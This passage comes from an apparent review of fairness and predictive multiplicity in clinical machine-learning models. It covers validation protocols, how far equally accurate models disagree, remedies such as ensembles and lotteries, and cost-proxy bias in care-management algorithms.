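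On cervical cancer data with places for 10% of patients, this method picked the better model 60% of the time and ordinary validation did so 27% of the time, with ties in the rest. On breast cancer data, the figures were 52% and 20%. In simulations, the method did better in about 90% of the set-ups with places for 10% or 30% of patients. But the real-data figures are for the noise level that gave the method its largest advantage, and that level was more than ten times higher for breast cancer than for cervical cancer. Selecting the best noise level can make the method look better than it is, just as selecting the fairest of many models can make that model look too fair. A hospital that had to fix the noise level beforehand might see a smaller benefit.

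Zhang and colleagues leave fairness to future work. In principle, a hospital could use the same procedure with a disparity as the score, to find models whose disparity stays small when measurements are slightly wrong. This would not solve the problem of small subgroups, because a thousand noisy copies of 50 patients' records still contain information about only 50 patients. The hospital would also need to resample the patients.

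### What a sound protocol needs

The hospital should divide its patients into three sets, for training the models, choosing among them and testing the chosen one. It should use the test set only once. If it chooses another model after a disappointing test result, it has used the test set to select a model. Black and colleagues recommend that developers commit to a fairness analysis in advance and record everything they try. They also recommend cross-validation and confidence intervals for fairness measures, which are already routine for accuracy.

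The most useful interval is for the difference between the baseline model's gap and the chosen model's gap on the same test patients, because errors the two models share largely cancel. When the gap is measured as a range across many subgroups, the hospital should also calculate how large a gap chance alone would produce. In the example with ten subgroups, a measured gap of 20 points would not be evidence of unfairness.

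The precision a hospital wants determines the minimum subgroup size. If the model's sensitivity is 0.72, the hospital needs about 620 patients with the outcome in each group to measure a sensitivity gap to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If one patient in ten has the outcome, that means 6,200 patients per group. Many hospitals won't have that many for every combination of race and sex. They can pool several years of data or work with other hospitals, and otherwise should report the gap as uncertain. Merging small groups into "other" narrows the confidence interval but may hide the patients the model serves worst.

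Sensitivity should be reported alongside every fairness gap. In *Predictive frameworks for youth basketball*, a model of injury risk had an equal opportunity gap of zero between female and male athletes because it missed every high-risk athlete in both groups.

The last step is to test the finished model, with its coefficients and threshold fixed, at a hospital that took no part in developing it. *Predicting Agitation Events in the Emergency Department Through Artificial Intelligence* describes a good example, which used 630,000 visits to an urban hospital whose patients differed from those at the development sites. Researchers assessed performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, with 95% confidence intervals. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* points out that following a reporting guideline does not replace such testing.

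From the first day the model is in use, the hospital can compare how often it flags patients in each group. Gaps in sensitivity take longer to measure because sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have had the outcome, and a small subgroup may not have enough of them for years.

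## Patients whose prediction depends on which good model is chosen

When a hospital replaces its baseline model with a fairer one of equal accuracy, some patients get a different prediction. The fairer model corrects some of the baseline's errors and makes an equal number of new ones. Researchers call this disagreement between similarly accurate models predictive multiplicity. Overall accuracy and disparity don't show how many patients it affects or who they are.

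### How far two good models can disagree

With yes-or-no predictions, two models disagree about a patient only if exactly one of them is wrong. The number of disagreements therefore can't exceed the errors of both models added together. If the baseline has an error rate of L and the other model is within a tolerance of ε, they disagree about at most

L + (L + ε) = 2L + ε

of the patients. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proved this bound. With an error rate of 10% and a tolerance of one percentage point, a good model can disagree with the baseline about 21% of patients. It reaches this limit only if the two models never make the same mistake.

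The bound is very loose for the emergency admission models in Boston. At Boston's admission rate, the baseline and the FAIM model that Liu and colleagues chose are each wrong about roughly 28% of visits. Their sensitivity and specificity imply that the flag changed in at least 12 visits per 1,000 and at most about 560. The true number is probably well above 12, because changes in opposite directions cancel in the totals, and probably far below 560, because the two logistic regressions share most of their inputs. A hospital can run both models on its test patients and count the flags that change.

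Marx and colleagues define two measures of disagreement over a whole Rashomon set R with baseline f₀:

discrepancy = max over f in R of (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

ambiguity = (1/N) Σ max over f in R of 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the hospital switched from the baseline to one other good model. Ambiguity is the share of patients for whom at least one good model's prediction differs from the baseline's.

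Ambiguity can be much larger than discrepancy, because different models change the predictions of different patients. In one small example, 100 cases have two yes-or-no inputs, with 25 cases for each combination, and a case is positive if exactly one input is "yes". The four best linear models each get 75 cases right and misclassify a different combination. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, the most possible for two models with 25% error rates. But for each of the 100 cases, at least one model predicts differently from the baseline.

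Marx and colleagues calculated both measures exactly for linear models on eight datasets about reoffending and pretrial release. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. On COMPAS, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. When they instead trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties, ambiguity was only 10% and discrepancy 7%. A hospital that compares a few hundred similar models could therefore greatly underestimate how many patients the choice of model affects.

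The burden can also fall unevenly. In predictions of violent reoffending, ambiguity was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends these measures to predicted risks and includes medical data. Among its datasets, one on sleep apnoea had the highest ambiguity, while COMPAS had the highest discrepancy. The results varied considerably depending on whether the tolerance applied to loss, AUC or calibration error. The choice of metric therefore affects which models qualify and which patients appear to get similar predictions from all of them.

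### Who is likeliest to get a different prediction

Dai and colleagues worked out the chance that one person's prediction changes when someone draws a model at random from the full Rashomon set. In large datasets, the chance that it differs from the optimal classifier's prediction is close to

q = 1 / (1 + e^(C|2p − 1|)),

where p is the person's true probability of the outcome. C depends on the dataset and falls as the tolerance grows. If C is 10, the chance of a change is 40% for a patient with a risk of 0.52, 12% for a risk of 0.6 and 0.2% for a risk of 0.8.

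With a looser tolerance, the choice of model can also change predictions for people whose outcomes are more predictable. At a strict tolerance on the German Credit dataset, hardly anyone with a probability below 0.4 or above 0.6 had a chance of a different prediction. At a looser tolerance, that chance was no longer negligible for people with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

The share of changed predictions is much larger than the tolerance. With a tolerance of two percentage points of accuracy, a random model changed 12% of predictions on German Credit, 7% on Adult and 5% on Heritage Health, or about 9,000 of the 184,308 people in Heritage Health.

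Searching for the fairest model changes whose predictions depend on the choice of model. The search is still more likely to change predictions for people near the threshold, but it is also more likely to change them for members of the smaller group, because each change there moves the group's rate further. On German Credit, the model that removed the statistical parity gap changed the predictions of 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men, while random models with the same tolerance changed 6.2% and 5.1%. On Heritage Health, people aged 60 and over are both the smaller group and closer to the threshold, so the search adds to the changes they already face. On Adult, women are further from the threshold than men, and the search spread the changes more evenly between them.

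A changed prediction can help or harm the person. A woman whose rating moves from high to low credit risk benefits, but a patient who is no longer flagged may not have a bed requested early. Hospitals should therefore count changes in each direction separately. Dai and colleagues caution that their probabilities describe the largest possible Rashomon set, and a search limited to one type of model may change predictions for different people.

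### Disagreement in medical images

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) ran the largest medical test covered here, in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained each of four types of neural network (ResNet50, GC ViT, EfficientNetB2 and ConvNeXtBase) 50 times on each of five imaging tasks, for a total of 1,000 models. Within each set of 50, the models differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the last layer.

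| Task | Training images | Test images | Average performance of the four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound, malignant or benign | 546 | 156 | 83.9–88.5% accuracy |
| Blood cells, eight types | 11,959 | 3,421 | 98.7–99.2% accuracy |
| Chest X-rays, five conditions | 224,316 | 500 | AUC 0.876–0.899 |
| Retinal scans, four classes | 97,477 | 1,000 | 86.0–91.4% accuracy |
| Abdominal CT, eleven organs | 12,975 | 8,216 | 91.6–95.2% accuracy |

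The 50 ConvNeXtBase models gave conflicting predictions for 1.8% of the blood cell test images, and the 50 ResNet50 models did so for 48% of the breast ultrasound test images. Two models drawn at random from the same 50 disagreed on only about 0.4% of the blood cell images and 11.5% of the ultrasound images.

Some of the disagreement behind the 48% figure comes from bad models. Lockfisch and colleagues kept all 50 models whatever their performance, and the accuracy of those ResNet50 models ranged from 74.4% to 92.2%, which most hospitals would not call nearly equal. They kept them all because validation results did not reliably identify the better ones. On retinal scans, accuracy varied between models by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points on the validation images but by 3 to 6 points on the test images, which had a different mix of diseases. The blood cell result doesn't have this problem,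 since those models were all between 99.0% and 99.4% accurate.

The models also made many of the same mistakes. If the 50 EfficientNetB2 models for blood cell images had made errors independently, they would have disagreed on about 36% of the images, but they disagreed on 3.1%.

The researchers trained another 400 models to see whether larger networks disagree more, comparing versions of EfficientNet with 5.3, 9.2 and 19.5 million parameters. Disagreement stayed the same or fell as the networks grew, and accuracy explained most of the difference. On retinal scans and breast ultrasound, the larger networks were more accurate and agreed more often. On abdominal CT, the middle-sized network was the least accurate and agreed slightly less.

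This may not contradict Black and colleagues, who argue in *Model Multiplicity* that more complex models can disagree more even as accuracy improves, because they are more sensitive to random choices in training. Their argument is about moving from simple models to complex ones, while Lockfisch and colleagues compared only very complex networks. A hospital moving from logistic regression to a neural network could still see more disagreement.

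The researchers then tested a rule in which five models classify each image and a clinician decides if the models don't all agree. In the two cases below, whenever two separately drawn groups of five were each unanimous, they gave the same classification. Across all the tasks and networks, contradictions between unanimous groups were very rare.

| | Blood cells, ConvNeXtBase | Breast ultrasound, ResNet50 |
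|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two single models | 99.60% | 88.53% |
| Images classified by two models that must agree | 99.38% | 87.92% |
| Images classified by five models that must agree | 98.97% | 71.34% |

With six models, all six agreed on 75.3% of breast ultrasound images, and accuracy on those images averaged 92.4%. The best of the 50 single models was equally accurate, but the comparison favors the group because its average excludes the hard images. The outcome under this rule still depends partly on chance, since one group of five models may classify an image that another would refer. The experiments did not compare patient groups or examine effects on patients' treatment.

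### Making models fairer can make them less consistent

A fairness requirement can make models disagree more, even if it leaves fewer acceptable models. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained random forests to predict students' performance, changing only the random seed, and the forests mostly agreed. They then adjusted each forest to narrow the gaps in true and false positive rates between groups. The gaps shrank and accuracy fell slightly, but for about 20% of students, the seed now affected the prediction so much that it was comparable to a coin flip. About half of the students still got consistent predictions.

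A fairness limit can turn one best model into two. Suppose a model flags everyone whose score is above a threshold, and a threshold of 0 gives the fewest errors. At 0, the average gap between groups in true and false positive rates is 0.15, but the developers want at most 0.10. They can meet this limit by moving the threshold either up or down, and both moves cause the same number of errors. Everyone with a score between the two new thresholds gets opposite predictions from the two models.

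Even when models are equally accurate across groups, a patient's prediction can depend on which model is chosen. For example, ten models could each be wrong about a different 10% of the patients in each group. All ten would be 90% accurate in every group, but every patient would get a wrong prediction from one of them.

Later work by Dai and colleagues found more mixed results. When the tolerance was too strict to remove the whole gap, the fairest model usually changed more predictions than a random model from the set. Once the gap had closed, loosening the tolerance further did not make the fairest model change more predictions, but random models kept changing more.

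Hospitals can easily run the same check, although these results are not about hospital patients. FAIM draws its 800 candidates at random, so a second run may rank a different model first. A hospital could run it ten times and count the patients whose flag differs between the ten top-ranked models. If many patients' flags differ, the hospital should be careful about treating any one of them as the fair model.

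### Whether the choice is arbitrary

The main problem for Black and colleagues is that accuracy alone can't justify a decision if an equally accurate model would have given the person a better result. They accept that nobody has a right to a particular model, but add that achieving accuracy doesn't require giving anyone a particular prediction.

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that an arbitrary choice between equally good models is not necessarily morally wrong in a single decision. It becomes a problem mainly when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, because anyone it rejects then has no alternative. Black and colleagues reply that American lending laws seem to guard against arbitrary decisions whether or not the applicant can try another lender.

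The objection about scale probably matters more in medicine than it first appears, because many hospitals may buy the same vendor's model. Someone in an emergency also can't usually compare hospitals, so a single hospital's model may be the only one applied to them.

A hospital that chooses a model for its fairness can give a reason for its choice, which partly answers the objection about justification. Black and colleagues recommend writing a "meta-rule", which lists the properties that any acceptable model must have and explains why. A hospital's meta-rule might set a minimum sensitivity, limit the gap between groups and ban certain inputs. But several models may still satisfy it. When Marx and colleagues ranked the good COMPAS models by their gap in accuracy between African-Americans and others, 102 conflicting models were within one percentage point of the best on that measure too.

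### Four remedies

A hospital with several acceptable models can combine them, refer cases to clinicians when the models disagree, adjust the predictions until they agree, or pick one model at random.

| Remedy | Accuracy | Fairness between groups | Explanation to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average or majority vote | Usually improves | Can get better or worse | Easy for averaged logistic regressions, harder for other types |
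| Abstention and referral | Improves for patients who get a prediction | One group may have more referrals | The models disagreed, so a clinician decided |
| Reconciliation | Stays about the same | Not one of its aims | Possible through one simple model that imitates the result |
| Random choice of a model | Average for the set | Average for the set | Chance decided between acceptable models |

**Averaging.** A majority vote over many models disagrees with a randomly chosen model less often than any other rule does, so Black and colleagues recommend it for governments and others with a duty to be consistent. Long and colleagues prove that two averaged groups of models become exponentially less likely to disagree as the groups grow, and they present averaging as a way to keep both fairness and accuracy.

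But a majority vote of fair models is not always fair. Suppose three models each flag one of three patients in group A and one of three in group B. All three flag the same patient in B, but each flags a different patient in A. Each model satisfies statistical parity, but the majority vote flags one patient in B and nobody in A. The hospital therefore has to measure the disparity of the vote as well.

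Averaging the scores z of several logistic regressions is the same as averaging their coefficients, so the result is a single logistic regression that clinicians can read. But FAIM draws its coefficients around the best-fitting ones, so averaging all the sampled models that use the same inputs would roughly reproduce the best-fitting model and undo the selection for fairness. Averaging only the ten fairest models would avoid most of this problem.

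**Abstention.** When good models disagree about a patient, the case can be referred to a clinician, who must then resolve the uncertainty but may have information that the models lack. If good models disagree more often about one group, that group will be referred more often, which could mean more careful attention or a longer wait.

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, address two weaknesses of the simple rule. Different small groups of models can refer different cases, and models can agree and still all be wrong. Their method refers a case if the combined prediction is close to the threshold or if small changes to the input alter the models' predictions. On language tasks and tabular data, it let far fewer errors go unchecked than the same kind of check on a single model, but it referred moderately more cases.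 Their analysis assumes that the expert is always right, which hospitals cannot rely on.

**Reconciliation.** If one model predicts a 60% risk for a set of patients and another predicts 30%, at least one of them must be wrong on average, and data can show which. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, turn this idea into a procedure:

1. Find the two models that disagree most on validation data.
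2. Take the patients for whom one model's predicted risk is higher than the other's by more than a set amount.
3. See which model's predictions are further from the outcomes of those patients.
4. Move that model's predictions towards the outcomes and towards the average of all the models.
5. Make the same correction for new patients about whom the two models disagree in the same direction, then repeat with the next pair.

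In the researchers' experiments, reconciling the models' predictions often brought disagreement close to zero while accuracy stayed competitive. Reconciliation can't correct an error that all the models share, so the researchers add a step that compares each model's predictions with the outcomes of similar patients. Developers can then train a single interpretable model to imitate the reconciled predictions.

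Another optional step reverses a person's recorded outcome in the training data when the good models confidently predict the opposite. This needs care in medicine, because although some of these records will be mistakes, others may be real cases with unusual symptoms. If such cases are more common in one group, reversing their outcomes could train the models to miss them. The procedure also has no fairness limit, so a hospital that reconciles its fairest models should check the gaps again afterwards. Haghighat and colleagues mention an alternative that calibrates predictions across overlapping groups, but say it generally introduces additional bias.

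**Random choice.** Black and colleagues distinguish a random choice, which someone deliberately leaves to chance, from an arbitrary one, which nobody considered. They suggest that competing lenders or employers each draw their own model at random, so that the same people aren't rejected by all of them. Drawing a new model for every prediction suits frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as which advertisement to show. In a hospital, it could give a returning patient a different prediction, as could FaiRS's randomised predictors.

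### What lay people prefer

Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 358 American adults for *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*. Each participant considered one of eight tasks, two of which concerned health (detecting tumours in medical images and deciding who gets a preventive care plan). Participants rated the fairness of a model, then rated it again after learning that a second model agreed with human experts just as often but made different decisions.

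On average, the ratings did not change significantly, though participants became slightly less confident that the outcomes would be good and fair, and slightly more willing to accept the use of the model. They had much stronger views about what to do when the two models disagree. Given pairs of options, they chose a human expert 79.5% of the times that option was offered, and a random outcome only 27.9%. They also disliked keeping the original model, which is what most developers do. Training a more complex model was fairly popular.

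Participants preferred a human expert more strongly in high-stakes tasks. In each of the two health tasks, more than 80% of participants suggested involving a human when asked an open question before seeing any options. In most of the other tasks, participants preferred options without an extra cost, but in the health tasks the cost made no significant difference.

About 45 people considered each task, and they imagined the situation rather than facing it. The survey did not tell them that their own result depended on the choice of model, and knowing this might have changed their ratings. It also didn't propose settling the disagreement by choosing the fairer model, so it can't show whether patients would accept fairness as a reason for the choice. Some participants may simply have trusted people more than software, although two clinicians can also disagree about the same patient.

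Meyer and colleagues suggest combining the two popular options by using several models to reduce disagreement and referring only the remaining cases to a person. Clinicians' workload would depend heavily on the task. Under the five-model rule in the imaging study, they would have to review about 1% of blood cell images but 29% of breast ultrasound images.

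## Selecting patients for a limited number of places

Many care programmes have fewer places than patients who could benefit. Hospitals usually use top-k selection, which gives the k available places to the k patients with the highest predicted scores. Whether a patient gets a place therefore depends on other patients' scores as well as their own. Changing the outcome that the model predicts can change who gets a place much more than switching between nearly optimal models does. These models tend to rank the same patients at the top, so a hospital could search hundreds of them and still find none that selects certain qualified patients.

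### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best-known case is the care-management algorithm that Auerbach and colleagues later ran their test on. The programme offered a team of dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. The hospital referred other patients with scores above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who could also enrol them.

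*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at this hospital. Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to qualify for automatic enrolment. At the score needed, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

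The algorithm did not use race. It predicted patients' medical costs for the following year about equally accurately for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including transport problems, competing demands from work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

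A Rashomon set can do little about this if the hospital chooses its models by how well they predict spending. Every model in the set has to predict spending nearly as well as the best one, so it has to reproduce most of the spending gap. A stricter tolerance makes the models match that gap even more closely.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses from the year the algorithm was predicting, which no hospital can know in advance.

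A second experiment better shows what a hospital could achieve. The researchers trained new models on the same data to predict total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-costs model.

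Doctors corrected only a small part of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

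### How much the choice of outcome changes

*Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) compared the effect of changing the outcome being predicted with that of changing the model. It used the public, semi-synthetic version of the hospital's data, in which Obermeyer and colleagues had altered the records to protect patients while keeping the overall patterns.

The ordinary measure of ambiguity can be high just because some models flag more patients than others, so it does not suit a programme with a fixed number of places. The researchers therefore defined top-k ambiguity, which compares models that all select the same number of patients, k. One version is the share of patients in the baseline model's top k whom at least one other good model would leave out.

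For linear regression, they could describe the whole Rashomon set exactly. After a suitable transformation of the inputs, the set contains every coefficient vector w that satisfies

‖w − w₀‖² ≤ ε,

where w₀ is the best vector and ε is the permitted increase in the sum of squared errors. Across the set, the gap between the predictions for patients i and j can change by at most

√ε × ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

The gap between two patients' scores can change only by a limited amount from one good model to another. This limit shrinks as the patients' inputs get closer, so the gap between two similar patients stays nearly the same in every good model. Suppose a hospital has 30 places and a patient ranks outside the top 30. If at least 30 people are each ahead of that patient by more than the limit for that pair, no good model can select the patient. This check settles most cases quickly and leaves only a few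 for a slower integer programme.

To vary the outcome, the researchers trained one model for each of the three targets, put the predictions on a common scale and combined them:

score = α₁ × total cost + α₂ × avoidable cost + α₃ × chronic conditions.

The weights are zero or more and add up to one. Some public agencies already use scores like this. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, ranks homeless people for housing by adding up their predicted chances of inpatient mental health care, a jail booking and frequent emergency visits.

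With the outcome fixed, top-k ambiguity levelled off at just over 1% for chronic conditions and slightly above 2% for total cost as the tolerance grew. When the weights on the three outcomes could vary, ambiguity was nearly 5%. These figures are not directly comparable if the researchers used their formulas as written, because the formula for a single outcome divides by the number of places, while the one for several outcomes divides by the much larger number of patients. If so, the choice of outcome matters even more than it appears to from these figures.

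The racial make-up of the top 3% also differed by more than 10 percentage points between outcomes. The weights that selected the most Black patients were 0.05 for total cost, zero for avoidable cost and 0.95 for chronic conditions. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from predicting chronic conditions rather than from mixing the outcomes.

Mixing models can help more in other data. In a constructed example, one outcome favoured young patients, the other favoured old ones, and the disadvantaged group was mostly middle-aged. Neither model selected many patients from that group, but a weighted average of the two models did.

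A hospital has to choose which outcome to predict by deciding what the programme is for. It can't use a tolerance to make this choice, because a model of cost and a model of illness have no common loss to compare. It can still check how many selections depend on the decision. When there were places for 10% of patients, more than half of those selected got a place whatever weights were used, so the hospital could concentrate on the remaining cases.

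### Counting equally successful selections

Even after a hospital has chosen an outcome, it usually has more qualified patients than places. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Allocation Multiplicity* that a Rashomon set then shows only a small fraction of the selections the hospital could make. They define a selection's utility as the share of places that go to qualified patients, so two selections with the same number of qualified patients have equal utility, whoever those patients are.

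In their small example, ten people compete for five places and six of them are qualified. A model selects four qualified people and one unqualified person, so its utility is 80%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six qualified people and four ways to choose one of the others, which gives

15 × 4 = 60

equal-utility selections. Each qualified person appears in 40 of the 60, and each unqualified person appears in 15. In general, if n′ of n people are qualified and k′ of the k selected people are qualified, the number of such selections is

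C(n′, k′) × C(n − n′, k − k′),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. The number grows very quickly. With 100 people, 50 of them qualified, and 25 places of which 21 go to qualified people, there are about 2 × 10^19 selections.

Jain and colleagues give several reasons why a Rashomon set reaches so few of them. Many different models produce the same list of top k patients. Developers also judge models by their loss on past data, not by how many of the next k people selected are qualified. If the available data make some qualified patients look healthy, all good models may rank them low.

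### What hundreds of models selected

The researchers tested this with the same semi-synthetic hospital data. In each of 250 simulations, 1,000 patients competed for places. The researchers counted patients as qualified if they would have at least one, two or three chronic illnesses in the coming year, which applied to 55%, 32% and 19% of patients respectively. There were places for 10%, 25% or 50% of the patients.

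The researchers sampled models in four ways: varying the subset of inputs, resampling the training data, shuffling the training order, and slightly changing a neural network's weights. The first method produced scoring systems, and the other three produced neural networks. The researchers kept models whose validation loss was within 0.01 of the lowest loss from the same method. None of the models used race as an input.

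To measure racial disparity, they divided the average number of chronic illnesses among selected Black patients by the average among selected White patients. They treated a ratio above 1 as a sign of discrimination, because it meant that the selected Black patients were sicker. The table shows the results when 32% of patients qualified but there were places for only 25%. Each ratio is the lowest that the method found, averaged over the simulations.

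| How the models varied | Good models | Different selections | Lowest illness ratio | Qualified patients whom no model selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsets of inputs | 1,674 | 502 | 1.12 | 10.3% |
| Resampled training data | 997 | 997 | 1.12 | 16.3% |
| Shuffled training order | 959 | 75 | 1.19 | 28.5% |
| Changed weights | 999 | 54 | 1.18 | 26.5% |

For comparison, the researchers built a reference selection with the same utility as the models' selections. They chose the sickest qualified patients first, then filled the remaining places with the sickest unqualified ones, alternating between Black and White patients in ties. The ratio for this selection was 0.86, far below the ratio for any of the models.

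The models also selected much the same patients. Two randomly chosen models from the same method gave 95% to 99% of patients the same result, compared with 80% for two random equal-utility selections. With 250 places, about 25 go to different patients at 95% agreement and about 100 at 80%. Averaging the models' predictions did not make the selection more typical, as it chose older patients than a random equal-utility selection would.

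About 88% of the 250 places went to qualified patients, or roughly 219 of the 320 who qualified. Any single selection with that utility must therefore leave out about 32% of qualified patients. Varying the inputs reduced the share whom every model left out to about 10%, while shuffling the training order barely changed it. A hospital that wants variety should therefore vary the inputs or the training data instead of just changing the random settings.

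### How far the reference selection is a fair test

The reference selection uses each patient's illnesses in the coming year, which a hospital filling places today doesn't know. Some of the gap between 1.12 and 0.86 therefore comes from information unavailable to any model, and some may come from searching too few models. The experiment can't separate these two causes. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that such selections are hard to find with current information, and argue that knowing they exist should encourage hospitals to collect better data.

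The way the reference breaks ties also lowers its ratio. In a typical simulation, all 190 patients with at least three illnesses get a place, which leaves about 60 places for the much larger number of patients with one or two. The reference alternates between the races to break ties, so Black patients get about half of these places, although they make up about one in nine of the people in the data. A relatively large share of the selected Black patients therefore have only one or two illnesses, which lowers their average.

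The ratio can exceed 1 even when Black and White patients face the same cut-off. Suppose a programme admits everyone with at least three illnesses. If half of the White patients it admits have three and half have four, their average is 3.5. If half of the Black patients have three and half have five, their average is 4, and the ratio is 1.14. In the simulations with places for 50% of patients and 32% qualified, even the reference had a ratio of 1.21. Obermeyer and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing Black and White patients with the same score.

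The lowest ratio also depends on how many selections a method tries. The two methods that produced the largest number of different selections found the lowest ratios. The researchers could identify the selections with the lowest ratios only after seeing who became ill, so a hospital choosing a model in advance would probably do worse.

Another finding doesn't depend on the reference selection. All the good models gave Black patients systematically lower predictions than equally sick White patients. The most likely explanation is that 13 of the inputs were costs from the previous year, such as spending on specialists or medicines. Predicting illness instead of cost removes the most direct source of the bias, but using past spending as an input can bring some of it back. All these results come from altered data from one hospital, so the exact ratios may not hold even for that hospital's real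 patients.

### A lottery near the cut-off

Jain and colleagues also tested a partial lottery, which needs only one model:

1. Give three-quarters of the places to the patients with the highest scores.
2. Take the next patients on the list, twice as many as there are places left.
3. Draw the remaining places among them, with better chances for patients with higher scores.

With 250 places, about 188 patients get in outright and about 125 more enter a lottery for the other 62. The table compares the lowest illness ratios from all nine settings. The last column shows how the share of places that went to qualified patients under the lottery differed from the average for the sampled models.

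| Places | Qualified | Reference | Four sampling methods | Lottery | Change in utility, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 0.90 | 0.97–1.10 | 1.04 | +0.1 |
| 10% | 32% | 0.95 | 0.92–1.11 | 1.07 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 55% | 1.00 | 0.90–1.13 | 1.09 | +0.2 |
| 25% | 19% | 1.06 | 1.12–1.19 | 1.10 | −0.9 |
| 25% | 32% | 0.86 | 1.12–1.19 | 1.11 | −0.7 |
| 25% | 55% | 0.92 | 1.10–1.20 | 1.14 | 0.0 |
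| 50% | 19% | 1.20 | 1.25–1.30 | 1.24 | −0.2 |
| 50% | 32% | 1.21 | 1.25–1.31 | 1.23 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.90 | 1.24–1.30 | 1.23 | −1.9 |

Jain and colleagues estimated that the lottery reduced utility by around 1%. In the setting with 250 places and 320 qualified patients, this meant about two fewer qualified people were selected. When the lottery was widened to half of the places, utility in that setting fell by about four points.

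The benefits were less consistent. The results don't support the researchers' claim that the lottery did better than every sampling method on all their fairness measures. The lottery had the lowest illness ratio in only five of the nine settings, by at most 0.02, while the ratios typically varied by more than 0.1 between simulations. With places for 25% of patients and 55% qualified, two of the sampling methods produced lower ratios. With places for 10%, the closest setting to the real programme's automatic 3%, varying the inputs produced ratios below 1. A hospital would also hold only one lottery, but the lottery's figures are the lowest from 1,000 draws.

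The lottery spread the places among more people than sampling models did. With places for half of the patients, 89% of patients got the same result in two draws of the lottery, compared with 94% to 99% under two sampled models. But the lottery gives no chance to patients far down the list, such as a qualified patient ranked 400th when there are 250 places.

### The case for and against lotteries in care

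The main moral argument for a lottery is that patients with equal claims should have equal chances when there aren't enough places for all of them. Jain and colleagues infer this from the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness, which holds that people should receive goods in proportion to the strength of their claims. Top-k selection instead guarantees one patient a place and gives another no chance, even if their scores are nearly identical and another good model would reverse their order.

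A lottery also makes it less likely that the same people miss out repeatedly. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied calculated new scores at each enrolment period. A patient whose illness the model underestimates may fall just short every time, but a lottery near the cut-off would give that patient a new chance each time. Random selection also lets the hospital test whether the programme works by comparing patients who won a place with similar patients who didn't.

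The usual objection to a lottery is that it can waste places on people who benefit less. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, argue more generally that hospitals should judge an algorithm by its effects on patients' lives. Their analysis suggests that the loss near a cut-off can be small. They compared two versions of a diabetes model that gave different screening advice to about 6% of people. The more accurate version increased the estimated overall benefit by only 0.2%, partly because most of the people affected were close to the screening threshold. By contrast, a patient near the cut-off for a care programme may benefit greatly from a place, but which of two similar patients gets it may matter little to the total benefit.

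Treating everyone above a threshold as equally qualified is harder to defend. Jain and colleagues treat a patient with two illnesses and one with six as equally good choices, and do not consider that some patients may benefit more than others. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off would choose the sicker patient and use a lottery only to break ties. A weighted lottery also keeps any bias in the scores. If a model underestimates Black patients' illness, their chances of selection will be too low, so the model still needs a better outcome to predict or better inputs.

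Health services have occasionally used lotteries. Oregon used one to allocate public health insurance, and Pennsylvania endorsed a weighted lottery for scarce COVID-19 drugs. A widely cited article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* also recommended random selection among patients with similar prognoses during the pandemic.

The public is less enthusiastic. *Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,380 people in 14 countries between November 2020 and May 2021. Participants read about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Half read that the clinic would draw names at random, and half that independent doctors would choose the nurses who would benefit most. Participants rated how appropriate their assigned plan was, from 0 to 100.

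| | Lottery | Expert committee |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 countries | 37.3 | 61.2 |
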